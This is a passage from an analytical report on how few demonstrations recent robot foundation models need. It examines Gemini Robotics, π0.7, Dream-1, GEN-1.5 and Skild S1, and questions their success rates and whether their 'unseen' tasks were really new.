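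Afterwards, the group trained both models on the robot's own attempts. The robot tried each task 100 times, a separate model scored every short stretch of movement, and the group retrained the policy on those stretches, with labels marking which had gone well. Then they repeated the cycle. People provided no further demonstrations, but they compared 100 pairs of attempts to train the scoring model.

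| Success over 100 trials | On-Device, demonstrations only | On-Device, after practice | π0.5, demonstrations only | π0.5, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing an object in a box | 93% | 100% | 59% | 76% |
| Inserting a bottle into a carrier | 70% | 98% | 50% | 56% |
| Passing a plate between hands | 53% | 96% | 5% | 30% |

Given the same demonstrations, On-Device succeeded at the plate task ten times as often as π0.5. Chen and colleagues credit On-Device's more extensive pretraining, but they acknowledge that the models also differ in design and size and that their experiment cannot separate these factors.

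Practice also raised success on the plate task from 53% to 96%, and the robot learned to try again after a failed insertion, which no demonstrator had shown it. Failed attempts were useful training data, since success reached only about 84% when the group kept just the best 30% of attempts. Because practice takes robot time and carries some risk of damage, it is hard to treat the number of demonstrations as a full measure of the effort needed to reach a high success rate.

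When DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, it gave its only clear figure for how many examples a new robot body takes. Parada (2026) wrote in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that On-Device 2 adapts to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. She said the method had worked on three robots (Dexmate, SO101 and Trossen), and that it worked even when a robot's shape, sensors and joints were very different.

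But the post doesn't give a success rate for the adapted robots, so nobody can convert the figure into N(q). It is also unclear whether the 200 examples teach the robot one task or several. If they teach only one, the robot needs about as many demonstrations as the Unitree G1, whose two hours of recordings would contain 240 demonstrations at 30 seconds each. If they are enough for the robot to use many of the skills the model has already learned, the number of demonstrations needed has fallen substantially.

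### Tasks outside the training data

Google DeepMind claims on its product page for *Gemini Robotics 2* that the model can complete a variety of tasks "even if it hasn't been trained on them before". This would mean useful zero-shot success. However, Parada reports no success rates in the launch post and doesn't identify which of the tasks described there were missing from the training data.

The launch video is little help in judging how many examples a new task takes. *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* (Bonk, 2026) mentions robots cleaning up rubbish and picking up watering cans, but a robot that had practised with watering cans for weeks could look the same on film as one that had never encountered them.

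There is better evidence for version 1.5. DeepMind's 230 test tasks included new tasks in new environments, and on these the model did better than the earlier versions on all three robots. The tests mostly used partial-credit scores, and the comparison with On-Device was uneven because that model had trained on less data. The results are evidence that zero-shot performance was improving, but they don't show that the new tasks involved new movements.

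### The Mercedes-Benz trial

DeepMind announced version 2.5 on 10 November 2026, along with results from a trial in two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle required. It worked on active production lines, and DeepMind reports that it succeeded 96% of the time. A planning model tracked the overall job while version 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

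Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that the models had improved greatly over a few weeks of additional training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory. Working out the number of demonstrations from this would require knowing how many people were recording and how much of the training used other methods. Fang and colleagues achieved a rate of one demonstration every three minutes, at which a single operator would record 2,400 in three working weeks. The training for the factory could easily have involved as many demonstrations as the long jobs of March 2025.

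DeepMind's 96% success rate could be for individual brackets or for whole trays. If it is for brackets and a tray holds ten, the robot would fill only about two-thirds of trays without a mistake, rather than 96%. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which summarises an Ars Technica report, reports that DeepMind director Kanishka Rao expects the remaining 4% to be difficult. In the same article, Parada says developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different tasks.

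DeepMind tested version 2.5 in the laboratory on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. It reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than for earlier versions, depending on the task. These must be relative gains, because a rise of 100 percentage points would mean going from 0% to 100%. A 100% gain could therefore mean a rise from 45% to 90%, or from 5% to 10%.

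A second article from Infobae claims that version 2.5 lets robots learn more than 200 new tasks in weeks instead of months. That would be strong evidence that new tasks need fewer demonstrations, but the article probably combines two separate facts, the tests on 200 tasks and the weeks of training for the factory. *Передовые гуманоидные роботы уже трудятся на заводах Mercedes-Benz* (2026), a Russian news report, quotes a more cautious claim from DeepMind, that the model lets a robot learn a wider range of skills and learn them faster.

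### Simulated practice in place of demonstrations

For version 2.5, DeepMind also used Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's latest general-purpose models, to produce simulated practice. Argon built a detailed digital copy of a real scene from camera recordings and generated thousands of simulated trials in it. DeepMind combined these trials with real demonstrations and said this helped the robots cope with new objects and scenes sooner. Its researchers also used Argon to work out from video why a robot had failed.

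Simulation had already reduced the need for physical robots in testing before it contributed to training with Argon. While developing version 1.5, DeepMind did more than 90% of its test runs in a simulator, which saved time. It had first confirmed that models ranked much the same there as on real robots.

Simulation can replace demonstrations that differ only in their surroundings. Once an operator has shown how to lift a bracket, a simulator can vary the lighting, the position of the bin and the arrangement of the parts, so nobody has to record each combination. Simulation is less reliable when success depends on touch and friction, such as when two brackets are caught on each other, because the simulated contact may be wrong. DeepMind still used real demonstrations, and without a comparison between models trained with and without Argon's trials, we can't tell how many demonstrations those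 trials replaced.

### Fewer demonstrations or harder tasks

| Version | What was new | Data for the new task or robot | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics, March 2025 | Short tasks | Up to 100 demonstrations each | Over 70% on 7 of 8 |
| | Long jobs | 2,000–5,000 demonstrations each | 79% on average |
| | Franka arms | "A small amount" | 63% on average |
| On-Device, June 2025 | Short tasks | Under 100 demonstrations each | About 68% on average |
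| | Unitree G1 humanoid (tested 2026) | 2 hours per task | 53–93% |
| 1.5, September 2025 | Tasks from another robot | None on the robot tested | Higher than earlier models |
| On-Device 2, July 2026 | Two-armed robots | Typically under 200 examples | Not stated |
| 2.5, November 2026 | Sorting brackets in a factory | A few weeks of extra training | 96% |

DeepMind measured everything in the table except the results on the Unitree G1. The table has no task that both an early and a late version learned, so it cannot directly show whether newer versions need fewer demonstrations. The closest to a fair comparison is from June 2025, when the cloud version reached 80%, On-Device 68% and an older on-device model 53% on the same tasks with similar numbers of demonstrations. This supports the idea that stronger models learn more from each demonstration, but it compares models available at one time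 and gives little evidence about the trend since.

The figures suggest that a similar number of demonstrations now teaches harder tasks. In March 2025, up to 100 demonstrations taught a short task to the type of robot that had supplied all of the model's earlier demonstrations. By July 2026, fewer than 200 were enough to get some useful work out of an unfamiliar robot. An easy task on a familiar robot probably takes fewer demonstrations than it did, since adapting to a new body should be harder, but this inference depends on success rates that DeepMind hasn't published. The developers still needed weeks of additional training for the one job that had to work on a production line. Repeating the original eight tasks on version 2.5 with 5, 20 and 100 demonstrations, with ten trials of each combination, would take 240 trials and show directly how far the number of demonstrations needed has fallen.

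## π0.7 and Dream-1: unseen tasks attempted from instructions alone

In April 2026 Physical Intelligence presented π0.7, a model that attempted tasks for which the company had deliberately collected no demonstrations. Ai, Amin and colleagues report in *π0.7* that the model succeeded 60–80% of the time on unseen tasks and on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, and often more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data. In October 2026 the start-up Dream Labs went further, claiming that its model, Dream-1, could control robots that were not in its training data.

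Both companies make claims about zero-shot success, or S(0). The numbers for π0.7 are good, but it is surprisingly hard to establish which of its tasks were new.

### A more detailed prompt

π0.7 is a VLA with about 5 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as the largest RT-2. Gemma 3, an open vision-language model from Google, accounts for about 4 billion of them. Another 860 million belong to the "action expert", a smaller network that generates the movements. Physical Intelligence's earlier models received little more than a short description of the task. π0.7 can receive much more.

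| Part of the prompt | Example | Where it comes from when the robot is working |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Peel vegetables | The user |
| Subtask | Pick up the peeler | A planning model or a person |
| Speed | 8,000 time steps | A setting faster than about 85% of recordings of the task |
| Quality | 5 out of 5 | Always 5 |
| Mistake | No | Always no |
| Control mode | Joint angles or gripper position | The developers |
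| Subgoal images | The peeler in the gripper, as each camera would see it | A separate image model |

During training, Ai and colleagues randomly left out parts of the prompt so that the model would learn to work with whichever parts it received. They included subgoal images in only a quarter of the examples. When the prompt includes a picture of the result, the model only has to work out which movement connects two images, which is much easier to learn.

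Subgoal images supply details that are awkward to put into words, such as how the gripper should hold the handle when the instruction is "open the fridge door". Physical Intelligence adapted BAGEL, an image model with 14 billion parameters, to generate them. The model takes the current camera views and the subtask, and produces the views the cameras should have at the end of the subtask. It makes a new set of images when the subtask changes or after four seconds. Each set takes 1.25 seconds to generate on four high-end graphics processors, and the robot keeps moving during that time.

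The image model learned from web images and videos of people as well as robot recordings, so it can depict results that no robot in the data produced. It also makes the system larger than the figure of 5 billion parameters suggests. With subgoal images switched on, the two networks have about 19 billion parameters in total, most of which are not used to control an arm.

### Learning from poor recordings

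Robotics teams usually filter out clumsy demonstrations because a policy that learns from them becomes clumsy too. Physical Intelligence kept them, including failures. It also added recordings of its earlier models, some of which had been trained on a single task by reinforcement learning. People scored the quality of the recordings from 1 to 5 and marked the stretches that contained mistakes.

To see why the labels help, write m for the label on a recording. A model that never receives m learns a mixture of everything in the data:

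P(movement | scene, task) = Σₘ P(m | scene, task) × P(movement | scene, task, m).

Suppose 30% of the shirt-folding recordings are good and the rest are slow or sloppy. Without labels, the model will imitate good folding about 30% of the time, or blend the good and bad movements into something worse. With labels, it learns the last term separately for each value of m, so the developers can ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. The sloppy recordings are still useful because they include crumpled sleeves and bad grips that an expert would rarely produce, and the model can learn about those situations without copying the sloppy work. The developers can also strengthen the labels' effect by having the model compute one movement with the labels and one without, then increasing the difference between them.

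Ai and colleagues tested this on folding T-shirts and shorts. They sorted the human demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained eight models from scratch, one with labels and one without on each of four datasets: the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of the demonstrations. Adding worse data kept improving the models trained with labels, but it could make those trained without labels worse. The comparison is clean but covers only one task.

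On a wider set of jobs (laundry, making espresso and building cardboard boxes), removing either the labels or the recordings of robots at work also reduced performance, mostly in successes per hour. With both, π0.7 matched the specialist models that Physical Intelligence had trained separately for each job. This removes the need for a round of fine-tuning but not for demonstrations, since the data for all these jobs was already in the general training set.

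### Unfamiliar kitchens and unusual instructions

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 with new wording in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data. They wrote 14 scenarios, each a series of three to six instructions for tidying, moving things, using furniture or wiping up spills. π0.7 followed a high share of the instructions and did significantly better than π0.5 and its successor π0.6 in the same rooms.

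The training data was so varied that the team couldn't tell how new those instructions were, so they also wrote some deliberately odd ones. All three models could pick up a spoon from an office desk when asked for one by name. π0.7 was much better than the others at picking up "the object I would use to eat soup" or the fruit on the largest plate, and subgoal images improved its performance further.

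In two other tests, the robot had to do the reverse of what its training recordings showed. In Physical Intelligence's recordings of clearing a table, rubbish always goes in the bin and dishes go in a tub, and a model trained on them may do that whatever the instruction is. The team told the robot to throw away seven dishes and utensils and put five pieces of rubbish in the tub. They also told it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when every recording showed food going the other way. Earlier models struggled with both tasks. π0.7 did much better, although it depended on the subgoal images for the microwave task.

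These tests extend the RT-2 and π0.5 results to harder instructions and rooms, but the arm still mostly picks things up, puts them down and opens doors.

### Folding shirts with a heavier robot

The shirt-folding experiment comes closer to testing new movement. Physical Intelligence had collected most of its folding demonstrations on a small, light, two-armed robot, and none on a pair of UR5e industrial arms. The UR5e arms are longer and much heavier, stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge, and have different grippers. To find out how hard the task was, Ai and colleagues recruited ten of their most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of teleoperation but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each made three attempts without practising.

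| Folding a T-shirt with the UR5e arms | π0.7 with subgoal images | Expert operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80.6% |
| Average progress | 85.6% | 90.9% |

A success required all three folds to be in roughly the right place and full marks for neatness, so the standard was fairly strict. But each shirt started flat on the table, which is easier than pulling it from a basket. The operators made 30 attempts, so a success rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 61% to 92%. (A rate of 80.6% isn't possible from 30 attempts, so one of those two figures must be slightly off.) The paper doesn't give the robot's number of attempts. The results are therefore similar, but the data can't show that they match to within a percentage point.

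On the small robot, operators often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. With the UR5e arms, π0.7 lowered the gripper straight down onto the cloth, which better suits the arms' size and position, so it was evidently not replaying the recorded folding movements. It may have learned the vertical grasp from UR5e demonstrations of other tasks, which included putting a pouch into a backpack and nesting food containers.

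That also limits what the experiment shows. As in DeepMind's tests of motion transfer, the model had already learned to control the robot and had learned the task from another robot, so only the combination was new. N(80%) for that combination was zero, and demonstrations from operators who had been allowed to practise would presumably have raised the success rate further.

Physical Intelligence tested successive models on several simpler transfers, allowing a comparison between models that DeepMind's figures don't. π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 could all set a table on a robot that had no data for that task, when the data came from several other types of robot. When all the data came from the UR5e arms and the test used the small robot, π0.5 did very poorly on one or both tasks, while π0.6 and π0.7 did well. When the data came from the small robot and the test used a single UR5e arm, only π0.7 did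 well at putting shirts into a bag. It dropped them in from above, whereas the small robot's operators had used a second arm to hold the bag open. Newer models coped with larger differences between robots, though Physical Intelligence had changed the data, the prompt and the design between models.

### Short tasks with no demonstrations

Ai and colleagues then tested π0.7 on short tasks that were entirely absent from the robot data: pressing down the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker, wiping objects such as a ruler or headphones with a cloth, and spinning things such as a desk fan or a set of gears. π0.7 could perform them from the instruction alone, and adding subgoal images made little difference.

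RT-2 was poor at wiping, so this is progress, but it doesn't show that the movement was new to π0.7. Physical Intelligence had already trained an earlier model to clean windows, and π0.7's training data probably included wiping of some kind. The headphones were a new object that required adjusting a known movement. Spinning a desk fan is more likely to be a movement nobody had demonstrated.

The team used some of these tasks to test what kind of data produces zero-shot success. They trained one model without the 20% of robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first did significantly worse on every task. A company that wants its robots to do new things would therefore gain more from recording many different tasks than from recording more hours of the same ones. π0.5 had already shown the same benefit from recording in more homes.

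### Coaching a robot to load an air fryer

π0.7 could not manage longer unseen jobs from a single instruction. Ai and colleagues tried cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, tipping food out of one, and toasting a bagel. These take up to five minutes and several stages, and they write that simply asking for them "would not work".

The robot did succeed when a person coached it through the job. In the air fryer task, the coach watched the robot and gave each instruction when it was ready: grasp the handle with the left hand, open the fryer, pick up the sweet potato with the right hand, put it in, and close the fryer. Earlier models did badly even with coaching, because they didn't follow each instruction well enough.

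Coaching changes only the words in the prompt. The same network that failed on its own still moves the arms, so it must already have been able to make each movement, at least some of the time. It lacked knowledge of which step came next. π0.5 had a similar weakness when GPT-4 planned for it, and in both cases the missing knowledge had little to do with motor control.

Physical Intelligence then used records of the coaching sessions to train a replacement for the coach. Each record contains the camera images, the overall task, the instructions given so far and the next instruction. The team fine-tuned a copy of π0.7 to predict that next instruction from the rest of the record. During a run, this copy gives the instructions and the original model carries them out. On five tasks, the autonomous version came close to the results with a live coach, and nobody teleoperated the robot to achieve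 this.

The scores give partial credit, so a robot that never closed the air fryer could still average 75% at loading it.

A coaching session is an unusual kind of demonstration because the robot produces the actions itself. It still takes a robot, the real objects and somebody's time, and a five-minute job takes at least five minutes to coach. Coaching mainly reduces the skill and equipment needed, because the coach has to be able to describe the job but doesn't need to steer two robot arms. Ai and colleagues don't give the number of sessions behind each autonomous version, so we can't tell whether coaching takes fewer recordings than fine-tuning on ordinary demonstrations. Coaching also can't help with a step that the model is physically unable to perform.

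### Whether the air fryer was new to the robot

Ai and colleagues write that their robot data contained no episodes of these kitchen tasks, although similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in datasets from other groups. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, Physical Intelligence found two episodes in which a robot closes an air fryer, plus some clips from DROID, the public dataset recorded with a single Franka arm. In one DROID clip, the arm opens the drawer of an air fryer and puts a bottle inside. The article attributes the count of two episodes to the technical report, but the paper doesn't contain it.

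The clips show most of the task, but with a bottle instead of a sweet potato. The Decoder compares this overlap to contamination in language models, where a model appears to solve a test question that was in its training text. Physical Intelligence responded that the clips were "quite different" from what its mobile robot had to do.

Ai and colleagues concede that with so much data they can't be certain which tasks are unseen, because a related skill may appear under another label or by accident in the middle of another job. They accept that the model may be "remixing" behaviour from elsewhere, but argue that combining learned skills to do a new task is what compositional generalization means. Either way, they say, the practical result for the user is the same, since nobody has to collect data for that task.

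They are right as far as someone who wants a sweet potato cooked is concerned. Two or three related clips would also be very little to learn from. DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model learned short tasks from up to 100 demonstrations each, all on the robot that would perform them. If a few clips, some from a different robot, made the air fryer task possible, then π0.7 needs very few demonstrations, even if it needs some.

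The distinction matters more for predicting what the next model will do. If π0.7 can assemble a new task from general skills such as pulling handles and placing objects, it should manage many tasks that, taken as a whole, resemble nothing in its data. If it needs a near match in its data, its abilities will depend on which tasks people have recorded. Kitchen jobs would then become easy early, while rarely filmed tasks would still need their own demonstrations. The experiment on varied data can't show which explanation is right, because removing the most varied 20% removes both breadth and near matches.

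A direct test would be to delete every clip of an air fryer, or better, of anything with a pull-out drawer, then retrain the model and repeat the coaching. Retraining a model of this size is expensive. It is much cheaper to search the data for the closest matches and publish them, as Generalist AI did for its dustpan. The air fryer clips show how much such a search can change the interpretation of a result.

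### Dream-1

Dream Labs released Dream-1 on 19 October 2026. The company's founders came from the NVIDIA research group that worked on GR00T, a family of models for humanoid robots. In February they had published a world-action model called DreamZero. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) argues that VLAs are good at understanding new instructions but poor at making new movements, and that models that predict video learn more about how things move. It reports that in tests on real robots, DreamZero generalized to new tasks and environments more than twice as well as the best VLAs.

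Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) describes the result that led to the company's founding. After training on 30 minutes of data from the YAM, a robot arm new to it, DreamZero could use the arm to attempt tasks it had never seen. Thirty minutes is about 60 demonstrations if each lasts 30 seconds. Those recordings taught the model to use the arm, and its knowledge of the tasks came from earlier training.

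Dream Labs says Dream-1 needs no demonstrations or fine-tuning. Customers connect a robot to it over the internet, from $3 an hour. The robot must have two arms with simple two-fingered grippers. *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains that Dream-1 outputs where each gripper should go and how far it should open. The robot's own software works out the joint angles, so robots with very different arms can follow the same output.

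Physical Intelligence had compared joint commands with gripper positions for π0.5 and π0.6 and found no clear difference, but those models had already trained on the robots used in the comparison. A model with no data from a robot can't predict what moving that robot's third joint will do, whereas moving the gripper "ten centimetres to the left" means the same on any arm.

The design also explains some of the limits 吕 lists. Because Dream-1 doesn't plan the path of the whole arm, it can fail near obstacles, when a joint reaches the end of its range, or on a robot whose arms move very differently from those it learned from. It doesn't cover walking, driving around, many-fingered hands or whole-body control. "Unseen robots" therefore means only new versions of one common type of robot. This still goes beyond π0.7's shirt folding, because π0.7 had already trained on the UR5e arms for other tasks.

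The evidence is mostly video. Dream Labs shows Dream-1 on 27 simulated robots and a range of real ones, including the PR2, a research robot released 18 years ago. Beta testers in about a dozen places, including KAIST in Seoul and Hugging Face in Paris, contributed clips of tasks such as folding a box and stacking cups. In its own lab, the company filmed a robot hanging up a mug, folding a shirt and pulling the cap off a highlighter.

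For each simulated robot, Dream Labs shows up to five runs that it describes as "picked". A model that succeeded one time in ten would produce five good runs in about 50 attempts. Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* notes that the viewer of a robot video may be watching the only success in 100 tries. The clips cover a range of robots and sites, so Dream Labs is unlikely to have tuned the model to one set-up. They are therefore decent evidence that Dream-1 can sometimes control an unfamiliar robot, but almost no evidence of how often it succeeds. Folding shirts and wiping counters are common in robot datasets, so the dispute about the air fryer also applies to Dream-1's "unseen" tasks.

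Dream Labs published an evaluation with the only overall figure for Dream-1, an average score of 59% per task. Each attempt cost about a sixteenth as much as one by Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The score may include partial credit, and an average depends heavily on the choice of tasks. For example, Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes how GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, briefly led a robotics benchmark called RoboDojo. It did well on tasks that required knowledge, such as arranging digits into the largest number, but struggled with precise movements. Testers unconnected with Dream Labs don't appear to have published any success rates for Dream-1 yet.

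Dream Labs also sells fine-tuning. When Dream-1 isn't good enough at a particular task or on a particular robot, customers can send a small number of demonstrations and get back an adapted version.

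## GEN-1.5 and Skild S1: a new task from a single demonstration

In August 2026 two start-ups, Generalist AI and Skild AI, presented robot models that attempt a new task after one demonstration. Both use in-context learning, which means the demonstration goes into the model's input and the weights stay the same. Generalist AI reports 59% success on short tasks such as opening a jar. Skild AI reports 66% on unseen tasks, but that figure is for individual steps.

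GEN-1.5 is the third in a series of models from Generalist AI, which has published results for all three. The results show how the need for demonstrations changed as the company added pretraining data, although the company ran almost all of the tests itself.

### GEN-0 and the value of more pretraining

Generalist trained GEN-0, its November 2025 model, directly on recordings of physical work, without starting from a vision-language model as most VLAs do. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) describes 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, about 90 times as many hours as in AgiBot World. The collection was growing by more than 10,000 hours a week.

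The researchers trained models of several sizes and measured how well each predicted the next movement in a task absent from its training data. Models with 1 billion parameters improved at first and then stopped, however much more data they received, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. So for this design, a model needs somewhere between 1 and 6 billion parameters to keep improving with more data.

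They also pretrained models on different amounts of data, fine-tuned each one on the same 16 sets of tasks, and found that the remaining prediction error followed a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α.

Here L is the error after fine-tuning, D is the number of recorded movements in the pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. If α were 0.1, for example, each tenfold increase in pretraining data would cut the remaining error by about 21%. The returns diminish predictably, so the company can estimate how much less task-specific data it would need if it pretrained on more.

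Prediction error measures how far the model's proposed movement is from the demonstrator's, not how often the robot completes the task. A small error at the wrong moment can still make the robot drop the cup. In tests on real robots, however, models with more pretraining also succeeded more often after fine-tuning on 5.6 hours of task data. The highest success rates, up to 99% in some cases, still required the full pretraining dataset and more than 550 hours of task data.

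### GEN-1 and an hour of robot data per task

Five months later, Generalist reported 99% success for GEN-1 with about one hour of robot data per task. The model had trained on more than 500,000 hours of recordings from people wearing low-cost devices on their hands. None came from a robot, so the hour of robot data had to teach the model both the task and how to control the robot.

| Success rate | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
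|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

GEN-1 serviced vacuum cleaners more than 200 times in a row without help. If the company didn't pick this run as the longest of many, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is above about 98.5%. This is much stronger evidence than the ten or twenty trials behind most robotics results. But GEN-1 did well on this task, and the company says that success rates on other tasks it tried fell short of 99%.

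GEN-0 took about 34 seconds to fold a box, so an hour of demonstrations at that speed would contain roughly 100. DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model needed up to 100 demonstrations to pass 70% on most of its short tasks, so GEN-1 seems to have reached a far higher standard with a similar number. But the company also used reinforcement learning, human guidance and new methods of running the model, so the rise from 64% to 99% can't all be due to pretraining.

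The company also says that in some tests GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task data. This is a direct claim about N(q), and it would be the most useful number in the announcement if the company had also named the tasks and given the success rate.

### How GEN-1.5 uses a recording as a prompt

By August 2026, GEN-1.5 had been in pretraining for more than eight months. Its developers were testing how little fine-tuning it needed to learn a task. They found that hundreds of training steps were enough, then tens, and eventually one, so they tried it with no fine-tuning.

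To prompt the model, a person performs the task once with a pair of handheld grippers, though a recording of the robot doing the task also works. The recording lasts between 3 and 12 seconds, and an operator drags it into the model's input. The input holds 30 seconds of data, and the robot's recent camera images and sensor readings fill the remaining space, so a 12-second recording leaves 18 seconds of memory for the robot's own attempt.

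The model then predicts the next movements from everything in its input, as it did throughout pretraining. If the input shows a pouch being unzipped and then the robot in front of a closed pouch, the most plausible continuation is to unzip it. As the robot moves, new images enter the input and the model corrects its movements, so it doesn't simply replay the recording. Because the weights never change, the robot keeps the skill only while the recording remains in the input.

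### Results with one, ten and fifty demonstrations

Generalist AI tested this on ten tasks, including opening jars, working zips and taking money out of a wallet. It also tried very short fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a robot model on a new task has typically taken tens of thousands of training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. *Il robot impara gesti osservando per pochi secondi* (Bai, 2026) equates one minute of this data with about ten demonstrations.

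| Data for the new task | Training steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration of 3–12 seconds | 0 | 59% on average over ten tasks |
| One minute, about 10 demonstrations | 1 | 66.5% on one task |
| Five minutes, about 50 demonstrations | 10 | 83% on average over ten tasks |

The average over the ten tasks passed 50% with one demonstration and 80% with about 50 demonstrations. On some tasks, one demonstration in the input did better than up to five training steps on the same demonstration data. The middle row is from a different test, so it isn't on the same curve.

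The announcement gives no success rate for the ten tasks without a prompt, so it is hard to tell how much the single demonstration contributed. GEN-1.5 does a lot unprompted. After light fine-tuning to put one block in a bowl, it sometimes sorted blocks by colour. TecnoAndroid's *Generalist AI, i robot imparano guardando video e improvvisano* describes an engineer who stacked cups in front of a two-armed robot to see what it would do, and the robot joined in. Such a robot might sometimes open a jar placed in front of it even without a demonstration. If it did so in 30% of attempts, the demonstration would have added only 29 of the 59 percentage points.

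Ten training steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%. Generalist AI takes this as a sign that fine-tuning rearranges knowledge the model already has. This is plausible, but the percentage alone is weak evidence because small changes to weights can have large effects on behaviour. The improvisation the company observed is more persuasive. After a single training step on five minutes of data, the model removed a sheet of paper covering the bowl, although that data included no covered bowls. Such behaviour was more common with fewer training steps, presumably because a lightly fine-tuned model keeps more of the varied behaviour it learned in pretraining.

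The skills it picks up from a prompt are also more brittle than those from fine-tuning. Xataka's *Hasta ahora había que entrenar a un robot para cada tarea nueva* reports that *WIRED* journalists saw the robots perform inconsistently and that the company confirmed the problem. TecnoAndroid compares the 59% with the 99% or more that practical work requires, and adds that nobody knows how well the skills work on other tasks and in other places.

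### Prompts from simulators, human hands and two recordings

Somebody still has to record the one demonstration, but not always with handheld grippers. Generalist AI could prompt GEN-1.5 with a recording made entirely in a simulator, where either a person or a simple script controlled the simulated robot. The real robot then did the task with objects of other sizes in other positions, even though GEN-1.5's pretraining contained no simulated data. In ordinary "zero-shot sim-to-real" transfer, the model trains on the task in the simulator first, which GEN-1.5 had not done. In some cases a person could also perform the task bare-handed in front of the robot's cameras, and the robot reproduced it with its grippers.

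GEN-1.5 can take two recordings as input together. The company recorded a person unzipping a pencil pouch and, separately, taking money out of it. GEN-1.5 did both in sequence, adding movements that neither recording contained, such as shifting its grip between the two steps. This suggests that long tasks could be built from a library of short clips. For now, the 30-second input has room for only a few clips at once. Two 12-second recordings leave the robot six seconds of memory, so a third doesn't fit.

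The videos show that simulated prompts, bare hands and combined recordings can each work, but Generalist AI gives no separate success rates for them. The company says that simulated prompts work for only some tasks.

### Why the ability appeared without special training

Robots had learned in context before. *In-Context Imitation Learning via Next-Token Prediction* describes a model that controlled a Franka arm and took teleoperated demonstrations as its prompt. Generalist AI says that earlier systems handled a limited range of tasks, objects or sensors, and that it did nothing to encourage in-context learning in GEN-1.5. The model trained on randomly chosen, continuous stretches of activity, without example demonstrations placed before them.

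The company has two tentative explanations. One draws on language-model research that links in-context learning to how words are distributed in text. A few words are very common and most are rare, but a rare word that has just appeared is likely to appear again soon. Movements may follow a similar pattern. The other is that physical work is repetitive. Someone packing boxes does nearly the same thing every few seconds, so a model can predict the next cycle from the last one. A prompt would then work because GEN-1.5 treats it as the previous cycle of the same job.

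Neither explanation fully accounts for the jump between the end of the recording and the start of the robot's attempt. The camera view, the objects and sometimes the hands change instantly, which never happened in the training data. Researchers could pretrain a model on recordings with the repetitive stretches removed and see whether the ability disappears, but that would be expensive.

### What GEN-1.5 may already have known

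Generalist AI says it didn't deliberately include the ten tasks in the pretraining data. It didn't exclude them either, and says it prompts the model "without regard to the pretraining data distribution". When it introduced GEN-0, it said it aimed to build a dataset covering every manipulation task people can think of. Jars and zips are common in homes. If one part in 10,000 of half a million hours showed people opening jars, the model would have trained on 50 hours of it, or 18,000 ten-second demonstrations.

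A demonstration lasting a few seconds could hardly teach a robot to grasp and turn a lid from scratch. 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* argues that such a demonstration can only show the model what to do now. Generalist AI similarly describes the process as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows".

The results show that N(50%) can fall to about one for short tasks made up of common movements. They don't show that one demonstration is enough for a movement that people rarely make in the homes, warehouses and factories where the company records. To find out, the company could use its existing tool for searching the pretraining data to check whether movements like those in its least successful prompts are scarce there.

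### Skild S1 and ten-minute tasks

Skild AI announced S1 on 25 August 2026, within a week of GEN-1.5. In *Introducing S1* (2026), the company argues that other attempts at in-context learning mostly involved short tasks or tasks already in the training data. Skild AI is a competitor, but the criticism is fair when applied to GEN-1.5.

S1's prompt can be a video of a person doing the task, filmed from that person's viewpoint. Unlike GEN-1.5, S1 was trained for in-context learning from the start. In each training example, it received a demonstration of a task, with no written instruction, and had to produce the actions for carrying out that task. The demonstration could come from a different room, camera angle or body, so to predict the right actions, S1 had to infer the demonstrator's goal, which objects in the new scene corresponded to those in the demonstration, and how much of the task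 the robot had completed.

Skild AI filmed S1 potting a plant, cooking a pancake, making filter coffee and assembling a kit. It says the tasks take up to ten minutes and that none was in the training data. For the potting task, the soil, pot and plant arrived at 8:54 in the evening. The team began recording at 9:16 and had one video by 9:22, and the robot started work at 9:27, so arranging the scene took longer than teaching the robot.

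Flipping a pancake is the best candidate for a movement that was new to S1. In *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model* (Wessling, 2026), Skild AI's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, said the company searched all of its data for any example of flipping and found none. If the search was thorough, S1 copied the flip from one video without having seen a robot or person do it in training. Its training may still have covered much of what a flip requires, such as sliding a flat tool under something and turning the wrist. Pathak also said that S1 isn't quite ready for people's homes and that the company hasn't yet scaled it to humanoids.

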